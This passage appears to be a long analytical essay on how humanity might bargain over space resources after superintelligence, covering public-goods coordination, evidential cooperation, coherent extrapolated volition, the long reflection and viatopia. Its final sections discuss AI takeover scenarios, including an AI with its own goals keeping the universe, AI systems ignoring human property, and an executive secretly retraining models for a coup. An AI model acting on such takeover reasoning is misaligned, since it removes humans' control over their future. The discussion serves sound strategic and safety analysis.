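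A larger population makes the contract more likely to succeed if each person's concern for the shared good stays the same, because the total benefit grows faster than the random variation in how many people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 percent as much as the private one, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it only 0.001 percent as much, the contract almost always fails, even though success would give each signer about $900 in benefits for a dollar contributed. Forethought puts the chance of success in this second case at 0.001 percent, but solving its equation gives about 0.1 percent.

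An agreement is far less likely to succeed in the main model, where each of 10 billion people values a dollar of the shared good at a five-billionth of a dollar of simulations. If nine tenths of them had to sign, each would sign with a probability of about 80 percent, so the chance of reaching the threshold would be practically zero. The $99 trillion therefore depends on some much stronger form of coordination.

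This argument has a gap, because its equation covers only the case where everyone signs with the same probability. The thousand people could instead name 900 particular signers in advance. Each of the 900 would then know that the deal depended on them, and would sign. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that when a public good is all-or-nothing, voluntary participation can have efficient equilibria of this sort. But the 900 would have to accept that the other hundred paid nothing, and a single refusal would end the deal, just as it would if everyone had to sign.

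A *dominant assurance contract* also pays signers a small sum if the deal fails. In the example with a thousand people, a payment of ten cents would raise the chance of success from about 33 to about 42 percent. The payment doesn't help more because people hold back mainly in the hope that the deal will succeed without them, in which case signers aren't paid. *Quadratic funding* attracts donors by matching what they give, but someone has to supply the matching money, and without taxes it's unclear who would.

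Economists have also proved that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. Since the 1970s they have designed schemes that give people good reasons to contribute the right amounts to a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2009) objected in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* that these schemes assume everyone takes part. In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of a private good and can turn any of it into a public good. Their utilities are x + 2 ln y and x + 3 ln y, where x is what each keeps and y is the amount of the public good. If both join an efficient scheme, they contribute 2 and 3 units, so y = 5, and the first person gets 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.2. If the first person stays out, the second still contributes 3 units, and the first gets 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.2. The second person would also rather stay out if the first joins.

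Saijo and Yamato prove similar results for a wide class of schemes, and in the most familiar ones the problem worsens as the group grows. Their theorems assume that people know one another's preferences and decide once whether to join. They mention experiments in which people cooperated more than the theory predicts, apparently out of spite towards those who stayed out. They also note that people would join if someone could credibly prevent the good from being produced unless everyone took part. That person would need the power to stop anyone else from producing it, and so would be something like a government.

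Repeated agreements might do better, since people could see who had contributed before and respond. Forethought has looked less closely at these, but worries about a trick that would undermine almost any voluntary scheme. Someone who expects a deal among all the people who care about the shared good could alter their own mind so that they no longer care. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would fund what they used to want. No test of sincerity would expose this, because the person would really have stopped caring. Everyone has the same incentive, so everyone might do this, and then nobody would contribute.

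The organiser could reply by promising to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, if people's past values can be verified. Those who altered themselves after that promise would only make the deal fail, even though their original values favoured it. But those who did so before it would be in a stronger position, so both sides would rush to commit first. All this is speculative, since nobody can yet edit their values so precisely and some people would surely refuse to, though AI systems might find it easier.

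### Making everyone contribute

Governments pay for most public goods today by taxing people whether or not they want the goods. Social pressure can also work, but mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands, and it is hard to adjust once people are pressed to contribute too much or to the wrong cause. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while letting one government, or a fairly small number of them, tax people for public goods they vote for. It argues against futures in which individuals have complete control over their own resources, or in which millions of independent states cannot make one another contribute.

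A grand bargain could include such a tax. Each party would own its galaxies but have to contribute part of their output to goods that the parties chose together. Unlike a division of territory, this would let even a party with very few galaxies help decide how part of the others' output was used.

People who don't value the shared good at all would lose badly. In the main model, such a person has a utility of 260 if nobody coordinates. If the government takes $9,900 of their $10,000, they have only $100 left for basics and their utility falls to 10. Everyone who does value the good goes from 260 to 505.

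If a billion of the 10 billion people were indifferent in this way, the other 9 billion could exempt them and still reach a utility of about 456, a loss of about a tenth, which seems modest. But anyone who cared about the shared good could then save $9,900 by claiming to be indifferent. Christiano would be happy to let purely selfish people opt out but sees no way to do it, since you can't simply ask people whether they want to pay more tax.

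Friedman accepted that this kind of reasoning justified taxes to guarantee the poor a minimum income, though he regretted replacing voluntary action with compulsion. He also saw that a majority willing to tax itself to help an unfortunate minority could easily become one that taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He knew of no remedy beyond the "self-restraint and good will of the electorate". A cosmic bargain might do better by fixing a maximum tax rate in advance, but a minority would have to secure that limit before it lost its bargaining power.

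Fairness also offers some support for the tax. In *Public Good Fairness*, Patten argues that relying on voluntary schemes creates a bias against ideas of the good life that depend on collective action. Someone who wants simulations of themselves can buy them alone, but someone who wants a million galaxies to contain flourishing strangers can achieve almost nothing without other people's money. Patten concludes that fairness sometimes gives states good reason to use general taxation to provide goods that not everyone values. This supports some tax, but hardly one of 99 percent on people who get nothing in return.

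### Cooperating without a contract

People might also contribute because they see their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. Suppose you are one of the million galaxy owners, and you think the others reason somewhat as you do. If you switch to the shared good, you should think each of the others is slightly more likely to switch, say by 0.2 percentage points. You then expect about 2,000 more galaxies of the shared good than if you had built simulations. Those galaxies are together worth 2 to you, and your own simulations are worth only 1, so you switch.

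This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, on which the right act is the one that would give you the best expectations about the world. On *causal decision theory*, only the effects of your act matter. Your act doesn't cause the other owners to do anything, so a causal decision theorist would build simulations. Many philosophers defend the causal theory, and they would reject this argument.

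*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) extends the idea to beings we could never meet or influence. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* sets out the proposal, starting from the claim that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse. If so, enormous numbers of distant agents may make decisions much as we do. If we give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours.

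Forethought thinks this suits moral public goods especially well. If you spend a dollar on simulations of yourself, similar agents elsewhere probably buy simulations of *themselves*, which you don't care about unless they are exact copies of you. If you spend it on the shared good, similar agents probably do the same, and you value what they all produce. The benefit of switching depends on the ratio

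(similar agents who share your public values) ÷ (similar agents who share your private values).

This ratio might exceed 10^30, in which case even someone who cared very little about the shared good would put nearly everything into it. People would have little reason to free-ride, because deciding to do so would be evidence that all the similar agents were free-riding too. The number of people who held power on Earth wouldn't matter either. The ruler in the main model, who spent nothing on the shared good, would switch to funding it if the ratio were above 5 billion.

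DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the ratio is so favourable, because agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose a thousand distant agents share your private values and decide exactly as you do, while a trillion others share only your public values. If you counted them all equally, the ratio would be about a billion. But if your choice raises each of the trillion agents' chance of making the same choice by only one in a million, together they count as a million agents, and the ratio falls to about 1,000. Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely values and ways of deciding are correlated.

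Uncertainty about which values other agents hold also reduces the gains from compromise. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers two types of agent who can each invest in their own aims or in the other type's, with returns that grow as the square root of the investment. If each type believes that half of all agents are of the other type, the best compromise raises expected utility by about 41 percent. If each believes that only a quarter are, the gain is about 5 percent. The gains shrink more slowly when returns are logarithmic, but an agent who is certain that everyone else shares its values still gains nothing from trade.

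The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without talking to one another. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might serve as an obvious meeting point, but shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise for a narrower one. Even someone who fully accepts evidential reasoning would have to guess what distant minds value before knowing what to produce. For these reasons, parties to a grand bargain could hardly rely on ECL. Those who accepted it might contribute without a tax, but those who rejected it would still have an incentive to free-ride.

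### What the money would buy

Even if people would fund what they jointly want, it might be worthless. Forethought mentions a public that agrees to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, or to punish wrongdoers excessively. On its view, the reserves would have no value and the punishments would be bad, while private consumption would have been at least slightly good. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is somewhat reassuring about projects that many people would hate, but less so about ones that nearly everybody supports by mistake.

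Under the earlier hypothesis, ordinary uses of resources achieve about a thousandth of the best possible value. If people pool nearly all their resources, with a 10 percent chance of choosing the best use and a 90 percent chance of choosing a worthless one, the expected value is about 10 percent of the best possible, or a hundred times that of private spending. But if there is a 5 percent chance that they choose the best use, a 10 percent chance that they choose something as bad as the best use is good, and otherwise they choose something worthless, the expected value is about minus 5 percent. In that case, letting everyone build simulations of themselves would have been far better.

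People may also pool resources for a good that only their own group values, rather than one that everyone values. In another example from Forethought, a nationalist values a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each contribute one unit to the nation, the nationalist values the total at 10 million, compared with 1 million if all 10 billion people each contribute one unit to the universal good. The nationalist will therefore prefer the national project, and others may prefer projects for their own religion or culture.

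If there are moral facts, many different people might place some value on whatever is impartially best, which would make it a natural thing to agree on. But humans might still favour minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind could have more joy or freedom with the same resources. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could correct this bias by bringing in the values of very different beings, unless the civilisations that practise it mostly value survival and growth.

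A good can also be too vague to attract enough support. In the main model, everyone values the same shared good. But if all 10 billion people said they wanted the galaxies to flourish, a third might mean serene contentment, another third adventure and the rest wisdom. If each group valued only its own version, a dollar from each of its 3.3 billion members would be worth about 0.017 to any one of them, less than the 0.025 they get from a dollar of simulations, so none of the three versions would get any money.

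## Agreeing on a process before agreeing on an allocation

People who can't agree on how to use the galaxies could start by agreeing on how to decide. They would promise to leave most of space alone while they work out what to do with it, and to abide by the decision. Allocating galaxies and setting any taxes would come later.

One reason to agree on a process first is that some decisions are harder to undo than others. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) points out that an AI acting on humanity's joint wishes could later switch to giving each person their own wish, but an AI that began with separate wishes could not make the reverse switch, because no single person's wish could rewrite the rules for everyone.

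Supporters also hope that people who reflect together will come to agree more. In a 2018 interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA 2020), MacAskill considered splitting the universe into ten billion shares and letting the owners trade. He expected this to go fairly well, but he thought that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it. He hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. He has since become much less hopeful about convergence, so the case for agreeing on a process first now depends more on the argument about undoing decisions.

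### Coherent extrapolated volition

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligent AI would do people's reflecting for them. It would model every living person and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so helping him means giving him box B.

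The AI would then look for wishes that many of these improved people share. It would consider how strongly people held a wish as well as how many held it, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one. Where it couldn't predict what people would want, it would leave the options open, and if its predictions were too chaotic everywhere, it would shut down. Applied to space, this might mean forbidding a few uses of galaxies that almost everyone would reject on reflection and leaving the rest undecided.

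The world doesn't have to pause during this process. The only restriction is on the programmers, who may switch the AI off but not steer it. Yudkowsky thought they might also need a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He would allow the programmers about three attempts at defining the procedure, because if they kept redefining it until they liked the outcome, they would in effect be choosing the outcome themselves. The process ends when the AI replaces itself with whatever people's extrapolated wishes favour, which could be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

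Yudkowsky had wanted the AI to balance people's wishes in something like a political compromise. Two days after drafting the essay, he decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. Otherwise, people who wanted to stop compromising would have to use the compromise procedure to decide how to stop. A grand bargain that required everyone's consent to any revision would have the same problem.

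Part of the aim of coherent extrapolated volition was to give people no reason to fight over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are devout but afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice he might accept is to include everybody and extrapolate their wishes far enough to correct his errors, so they should take that advice too. The argument is ingenious, but it only works on people who already suspect they might be wrong.

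Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates it with two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would program an AI with the other's number, and both would think a compromise in the middle was wrong by a factor of a thousand. But they could both accept an AI that weighs the evidence, especially before it has announced a result. The same account warns against trying the proposal with the first powerful AI anyone builds, because the goal is so complicated. Rival groups would therefore agree on it now and carry it out later.

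Yudkowsky admitted that the outcome could be terrible. Most people's improved selves might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. Arbital's answer is to give the project's contributors a veto, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they rejected the result, the AI would run the process again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. A second rejection would shut it down. This might prevent the worst outcomes, but it also makes being a contributor valuable, which gives people back some of their reason to fight.

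### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill want living people to do the thinking. Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security?*, describes the long reflection as the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere he suggested a million years. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans would judge what was right, at least to begin with. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, even if there are moral facts to find.

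During the long reflection, nobody would settle other stars or do anything else that might be a permanent mistake. The rest of life would go on, and Ord compares the period to the Renaissance. He thinks that before each irreversible step people need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at, but not a complete theory of the good. He suggests that steps which close off many options might require a long delay or a large supermajority. MacAskill allowed that the process might end in a compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

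Waiting would sacrifice very little. If three galaxies move out of reach each year, about 30,000 would be lost during 10,000 years of debate, fewer than two in every million reachable galaxies.

How to keep the debate honest is less clear. When an interviewer asked whether it would turn into politics, Ord agreed that political discussion today is very poor. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happened to be strong when it was made. Ord's standard could help judge the debate, but it doesn't include a method for running it.

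Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, worries instead that planning a better debate does little about the futures more likely to produce the worst suffering, which are those that pass a point of no return before anyone reflects. In his view, if thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds control the future, most of the terrible outcomes have already been avoided.

### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, describes a broader goal, of which the long reflection would be one version. A society in viatopia is heading towards a near-best future, though it is not yet ideal, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can see that a good education will help.

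MacAskill uses the term "societal primary goods" for things that are useful to a society whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and encourage people to examine their values, and its debates would tend to favour better arguments over time. He says the list is provisional.

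Viatopia leaves open whether everyone takes part in the reflection or only some people do, and it sets no date or test for when the reflection ends. Society would steer itself towards a better future as it learned what that was. The list names nothing to lock in except the institutions themselves, which should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Ord saw the same tension between lock-in and openness in the long reflection, and thought a few firm constraints might be the best way to keep everything else open.

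A reader commenting on the essay asked for a case where this approach would recommend something different from fixing urgent problems one at a time, since wealth and safety are worth having anyway. MacAskill's example is a choice between speeding up AI, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. Someone who only fixes urgent problems might choose the cures and find that they had given up the chance to decide anything else. So the two approaches can recommend different things, though a bargain would need much more detail before anyone could agree to it.

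### Starting with a month

Someone has to start any of these proposals, perhaps while states and companies are racing one another. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests asking for very little at first. He gets the idea from a more worrying possibility, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will rule for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure another forty. They could end up ruling forever without having planned to.

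Longer terms alone wouldn't keep the leaders in power forever. If they had a 5 percent chance of losing power in every term, they would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but they would certainly fall eventually. If they also halved the risk each term, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, they would have about a 90 percent chance of never falling. MacAskill thinks it's already possible to reach this point, well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

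He hopes that a short period of reflection could lead to longer ones in a similar way. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month, which it could perhaps do alone without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and later several more. Or, once someone has built AI that is as capable as humans and shares their aims, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world afterwards, including who gets which resources in space. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate. When deciding how long to continue, they would have better information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

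A commenter pointed out that the rulers want power throughout, and having it helps them get more, but nothing comparable sustains a pause, which people have to choose to extend each time. If each extension is twice as long as the last and has an 80 percent chance of being approved, a one-month pause has only about a one in four chance of lasting ten years. MacAskill's answer is that people may realize after a little reflection how much more they need. That is possible, but the leading country could equally realize during that month that it is about to win.

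The same commenter noted that a series of longer and longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. Another expected people who favour rapid progress to see the one-month pause as a slippery slope. Their concern would have some basis, since MacAskill hopes the pause will lead to something longer.

### Who would have to accept it

Arel thinks people will accept an intermediate state like viatopia much sooner than a full process of reflection. They have to be persuaded to hold off on large, irreversible changes until the reflection is finished, and then to act on what it recommends. Few people think much about the far future, and most would find it bizarre to let a superintelligence plan it. But nearly everyone wants health, security and more freedom. If viatopia provides these first, Arel expects people to move on to questions of meaning and altruism, and eventually to care about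 what happens to the galaxies.

Arel considers three groups. AI companies may be the most sympathetic, because their leaders already talk about transforming the world for everyone's benefit. Many signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which call for advanced AI to be safe and widely shared. The companies could build tools for reflection early and show policymakers what to expect. Governments have more power but think shorter-term. Arel puts the United States first, because most of the leading AI companies are there, and suggests that AI could search through huge numbers of possible treaties for one that every country would sign. A country that adopted viatopia alone might fall behind less cautious rivals. The public decides what is politically possible, and Arel thinks campaigners needn't mention the distant future at all.

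The case that companies would accept a freeze on space settlement is weak. Signing a set of principles in 2017 required no sacrifice, while a freeze might deprive a company of everything it hoped to win. Arel grants that companies may talk about safety to reassure investors and the public, and that competition may push them away from their stated aims.

The advice about the public is more troubling. If people sign up for better healthcare and later discover that they also agreed to let a process of reflection decide what happens to the galaxies, they may, with some justification, feel cheated and refuse to go along with it.

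Arel also lists obstacles that viatopia might make worse. People may want more as they get more, and some will always compete for status. Those who dislike the idea of moral progress will have the wealth and long lives to resist it. It's also hard to reward progress in the right direction before anyone knows what that direction is.

### Building up from smaller deals

Another approach needs no founding agreement. Some AI safety researchers hope that coalitions of people and AI systems will grow by making deals that benefit all their members. As with moral trade, AI could make such deals much easier to find, negotiate and check. A coalition would need an accurate picture of the world, members who understood their own interests, easy ways to bargain, and technology that let members prove they were keeping an agreement without revealing secrets.

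The coalition could use part of its gains to protect everybody, for example against engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and part to provide benefits for members only, which would attract others. Each successful deal would also help provide tools that made the next one easier. The proposal is meant to avoid both domination by one country, company or AI system and unrestrained competition that wears away everything people value. If the gains from cooperation are large enough, even a very powerful party might rather join than attack.

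This avoids settling the whole future at once, but it does little to correct an unfair start. In the researchers' example, Alice has two units of resources, Bob has one, and both double what they have every year. Bob is always one year behind Alice, which may not matter much while there are still galaxies to claim. Once the limited supply runs out, Bob can no longer reach what Alice had a year earlier, and if they have claimed space in proportion to their wealth, she'll have twice as much of it forever.

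The plan also works only if AI advances gradually and no one gains a decisive advantage before the coalitions are strong. Its supporters admit that there may be little anyone can do if attack turns out to be much easier than defence.

### Whether a procedure is easier to agree on

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's essay against maxipok thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on anything that locked in particular values, or even a particular way of making decisions.

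The example of the two scientists is meant to answer this, but it makes agreement look too easy because scientists already share a method. A commenter on the Arbital account imagined five people arguing about whose wishes the AI should count. One wants equal weight for every living person, and another wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. A rich person prefers weights based on present influence, a traditionalist wants to include the dead, and a parent of many children wants to include future generations. Arbital replies that "everyone alive now" is the simplest place to draw the line, and that those people can choose to include others later. But weighting everyone alive equally would give Americans about 4 percent of the total weight and Russians less than 2 percent. The commenter adds that equal weights would take influence away from nearly all the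 researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

A temporary ban on settling distant galaxies should be easier to agree on than a decision rule, because it is closer to a promise not to end the world. States could agree on the ban first and argue about the rule afterwards. The danger is that they never agree on a rule and the ban continues by default.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this could easily happen. He argues that many small changes add up over a few decades to changes that are practically impossible to reverse, so stopping them for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

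Supporters of the long reflection reply that it would only need to forbid changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answers that people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they put enough resources into it. The supporters' reply is stronger for space than for society in general. Launching a fleet at a distant galaxy is fairly easy to recognize, and if settlers can easily defend what they settle, it may be about as irreversible as anything people can do.

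### When the answer arrives

The parties might agree on a procedure and still not follow its answer. As earlier sections explained, Forethought doubts that most people would be moved to promote the good even under reasonably good conditions. Some parties would also have a strong reason to break the deal. In the earlier example of a war that destroys a fifth of all resources, two equal sides can each expect 40 percent from fighting. Before they reflect, each might expect to get half under the deal, so both sign. If reflection then leads to a split of 90 percent and 10 percent, the side with 10 percent would do better to fight.

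They could prevent this by guaranteeing each side at least 40 percent, whatever the outcome of the reflection. But then the reflection would determine only how the remaining 20 percent is divided. So a bargain about process probably has to settle part of the allocation too. The guarantee could be much smaller for people with satiable preferences, since a few stars might give them nearly everything they want.

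Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI carries out the result, so nobody has to be persuaded to act on it. But people also lose the chance to refuse it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at its plans, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they can overrule the AI, they may throw away a better future than they could have imagined, but if they can't and they made a mistake in building it, nobody can stop it. MacAskill prefers to rely on human judgement, which avoids this danger but leaves the decision with people who may ignore the answer.

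### Whoever doesn't wait

A freeze also rewards anyone who breaks it. The fastest ships would all travel at close to the speed of light, so a group that left ten years early would still be about ten years ahead when it reached a galaxy a billion light years away. If settlers can easily hold what they reach, that lead would be enough to keep the galaxy. A reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could stop people from acting alone during the long reflection, short of a totalitarian world government. MichaelA knew of no detailed answer, but thought that a civilisation that had already made itself safe from catastrophe would probably have solved similar problems. A long reflection plainly depends on whether anyone could police the settlement of space.

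People could also gain an advantage without leaving Earth. Arel worries about ideologies that tell their followers to have as many children as possible. A group that starts as one person in a thousand and grows 1 percent a year faster than everyone else will be a majority in about 700 years. If people vote at the end of a 10,000-year debate, the result may depend more on birth rates than on arguments. An AI that extrapolated the views of only the people alive at the start would avoid this. If people held the debate themselves, they would have to limit births or give votes to family lines instead of individuals, and many would object to both.

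### What people could do now

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists things people could do to prepare, though MacAskill stresses that he hasn't vetted them deeply. The best evidence is for AI that helps people deliberate. In the experiments described earlier, AI mediators and chatbots that asked neutral questions brought small groups somewhat closer together on public policy. None of the experiments tested whether people would put off something they badly wanted in order to keep thinking, as a freeze would require. Arel would like everyone to have a wise AI adviser, and cites a finding that therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI in 2025. The finding suggests that people will confide in AI, but not that doing so makes them wiser.

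The other proposals rest on argument. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* prioritises preventing autocracy after AGI, when human labour may be worth little and the people who can afford the most computing power will control the most intelligence. This matters for convergence because a ruler who doesn't need other people's cooperation has less reason to listen to them. Slowing down AI development would give people more time to think, though they might not use it for that.

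MacAskill also recommends both rules for space and explicitly temporary commitments, which work best together. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty signed today might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligent advisers. An expiry date would partly meet this objection, because the parties could replace the treaty once they had better advice. But it would also let whichever country had gained the most power in the meantime demand better terms.

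## The case for refusing a bargain or expecting none

A country or company that gets far enough ahead may see no reason to sign a deal or renegotiate one. Many critics of a grand bargain expect whoever controls superintelligence to take everything. Others think the parties could reach a deal but believe decent people should refuse it.

### Why the winner would share

Sceptics argue that a property right is an entry in a government's records and is worth only as much as the force behind it. They therefore doubt that shares in AI companies will become tradable for galaxies, as some people who follow AI closely expect. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish took it. A chief executive who personally controlled a superintelligence probably wouldn't step down because the board pointed to its legal powers. An AI with goals of its own would have even less reason to respect the records, since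 it could keep the universe rather than hand it over to humans who might later replace it with another AI.

Having many AI systems may not help us. They might respect one another's property because they would lose too much by fighting, but they wouldn't have to respect ours. People similarly build on land that dogs have marked as their territory.

The biologist John Maynard Smith's model of animal conflict offers a more hopeful view of property, in which animals do better by respecting it even with no police. Suppose two equally strong animals meet over a territory worth 10, and losing a fight is worth −20. If both always fight, each averages (10 − 20)/2 = −5. If both let whoever got there first keep the territory, each is the owner half the time and averages 5. If one follows this rule and the other always fights, the fighter gets 10 when it is the owner and averages −5 when it isn't. Its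 overall average is 2.5, less than the 5 it would get by following the rule.

The rule works because the animals are equally strong. An animal that wins every fight without injury gets 10 each time by attacking and an average of 5 by following the rule. The model therefore gives a reason why superintelligent AI systems might respect one another's galaxies, but not why they would respect ours. They might worry that robbing humans would weaken the rule among themselves, but they could probably apply it only to one another, just as people respect their neighbours' fences and ignore the territories of wolves.

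Even a much stronger party may prefer a deal if taking everything would destroy some of the resources. In the earlier example, a war destroys a fifth of them. A side with a 99 percent chance of winning can expect 79.2 percent of the original total from fighting, so it would do better to accept 85 percent. The weaker side would then get 15 percent instead of an expected 0.8 percent. But if the stronger side could win without destroying anything, it would demand at least 99 percent. So the winner-takes-all objection depends on how much a takeover would destroy, as well as on who would win.

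A person who wanted to own everything would need a lot of help, which is one reason to think that seizing control would be difficult. AI companies train their models to follow written specifications that tell them, among other things, to help users and obey the law. If this still works for superintelligence, a chief executive planning a coup would have to replace the safety staff with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then secretly retrain the company's models. The company would also have to stay ahead of every rival and government. If the plot failed, the officials and shareholders who had power before superintelligence would still have it afterwards, and they might well keep the existing system of money and property because they had no time to invent another.

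This reply holds only if training produces a superintelligence that follows its specification, which nobody can yet guarantee. It also does little to rule out a takeover by a whole company, or by a company and its government together. A small committee in control of a superintelligence might still strike a kind of grand bargain that leaves out nearly everyone else, dividing space among its own members. They might divide it in proportion to the shares they own, though an equal split seems more natural.

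An AI that took over might also leave something for humans without any bargain. Forethought suggests that an AI that cared about humanity to some degree might let people keep a flourishing society on Earth while it controlled everything outside the solar system. It might not need to care very much, because it would be giving up so little. It could have to give up more at first, though. If several AI systems were racing to expand their industry, and the waste heat was making Earth uninhabitable, one that stopped to build shelters for eight billion people might lose the race. People who depended on the AI's kindness would also have no way to insist on better terms.

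In space, rivals would probably see a takeover coming. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says today's research on space industry is as far from a self-replicating factory able to dominate the asteroid belt within a year as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory. Closing that gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, and such an effort would be hard to hide. AI might supply most of the labour, so this could happen sooner than the commenter expects, but launches and factories would still be visible.

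Noticing only helps if the others can respond in time. Forethought thinks space could easily end up under a "seizers keepers" rule, where whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. It expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

States may also refuse a deal that merely reflects who is stronger. In *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that countries sign agreements to escape brute force. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not produce. Such protection is most valuable to the weaker side and requires concessions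 from the stronger side, so both sides are most likely to want it before they know which of them will be stronger. If they wait until someone has won, the sceptics are probably right to expect no bargain.

### Ideals that are each other's nightmare

Equally powerful parties who want a deal could still fail to find one. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagined one person who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture for everyone in it. The reader thinks the two can't compromise.

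If two parties each dislike the other's control of space as much as they value their own, there may be no division that both prefer to leaving space empty. For example, each might value all of space at 1 if it controls it and at −1 if the other does, and value any division at its own share minus the other's. An equal division is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to each, the same as empty space. A 60–40 division is worth 0.2 to one and −0.2 to the other, so one of them would rather leave space empty.

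Equal rivals wouldn't even gain by avoiding a war if each were as glad to see the other's galaxies destroyed as it was sorry to lose its own. If they fought with equal chances of winning and destroyed a fifth of the resources, each would have an even chance of an outcome it valued at 0.8 or −0.8. That averages 0, the same as an equal split, so the main reason for equal rivals to bargain would be gone.

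*Stratified Utopia* replied that few people have values like this, because those who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about scale and so would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. It has no good answer for someone who cares only about whether any suffering exists on Earth, but suggests that such people are rare. Disputes over sacred sites such as the Temple Mount are more common, it said. The reader answered that some people want to end wild-animal suffering and others think nature has intrinsic value, so somebody will lose badly in any given future. The reader also expects people's moral intuitions to diverge much more as their power grows.

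Neither had any data on how common such conflicts are. The author's reply seems right about Earth, since a person who cares about the total amount of suffering would happily give up one planet for a galaxy. It works less well for the galaxies themselves, because if nature lovers fill theirs with wild ecosystems, someone who cares about all suffering will mind the suffering there just as much from a billion light years away.

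Bargaining over how the parties use their galaxies, as well as who gets them, may help. Suppose each party can find a use that it likes 70 percent as much as its favourite and that the other doesn't mind. If they divide space equally and both adopt such uses, each gets 0.35 instead of 0. In Tomasik's earlier example, the animal welfarists and the deep ecologists reached a similar compromise by removing the animals that the ecologists cared about least. Such a compromise would fail if one side loved exactly what the other hated. For instance, somebody who valued the hunt itself would not want a forest in which nothing suffers.

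Sacred sites are hard to share, but they make up almost none of the resources at stake. The parties could leave the Temple Mount as it is and still divide the galaxies, unless one of them refused to sign any agreement until it got its way over the site. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people could settle quarrels about life on Earth by agreeing to live there as traditional humans while millions of copies of them lived however they liked in space. This would satisfy only people who thought of the copies as themselves.

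### Giving galaxies to a dictator

A deal might be acceptable to everyone negotiating it and still be wrong. Suppose the United States and China develop superintelligence together and divide space among all countries in proportion to population. China would get about 17 percent, or 3.4 billion galaxies. If the agreement let each government do as it liked with its share, the agreement could protect a dictator's rule over vastly more people than have ever lived, for as long as it held. Those people would never have agreed to the deal, which seems troubling even if their lives were pleasant.

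A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* had a similar worry about fanatics. In the scenario's epilogue, everyone receives a claim on part of the universe. The commenter noted that the world has many religious fundamentalists, as well as secular fanatics, and that some people might keep their claims to be worshipped by whatever they created there.

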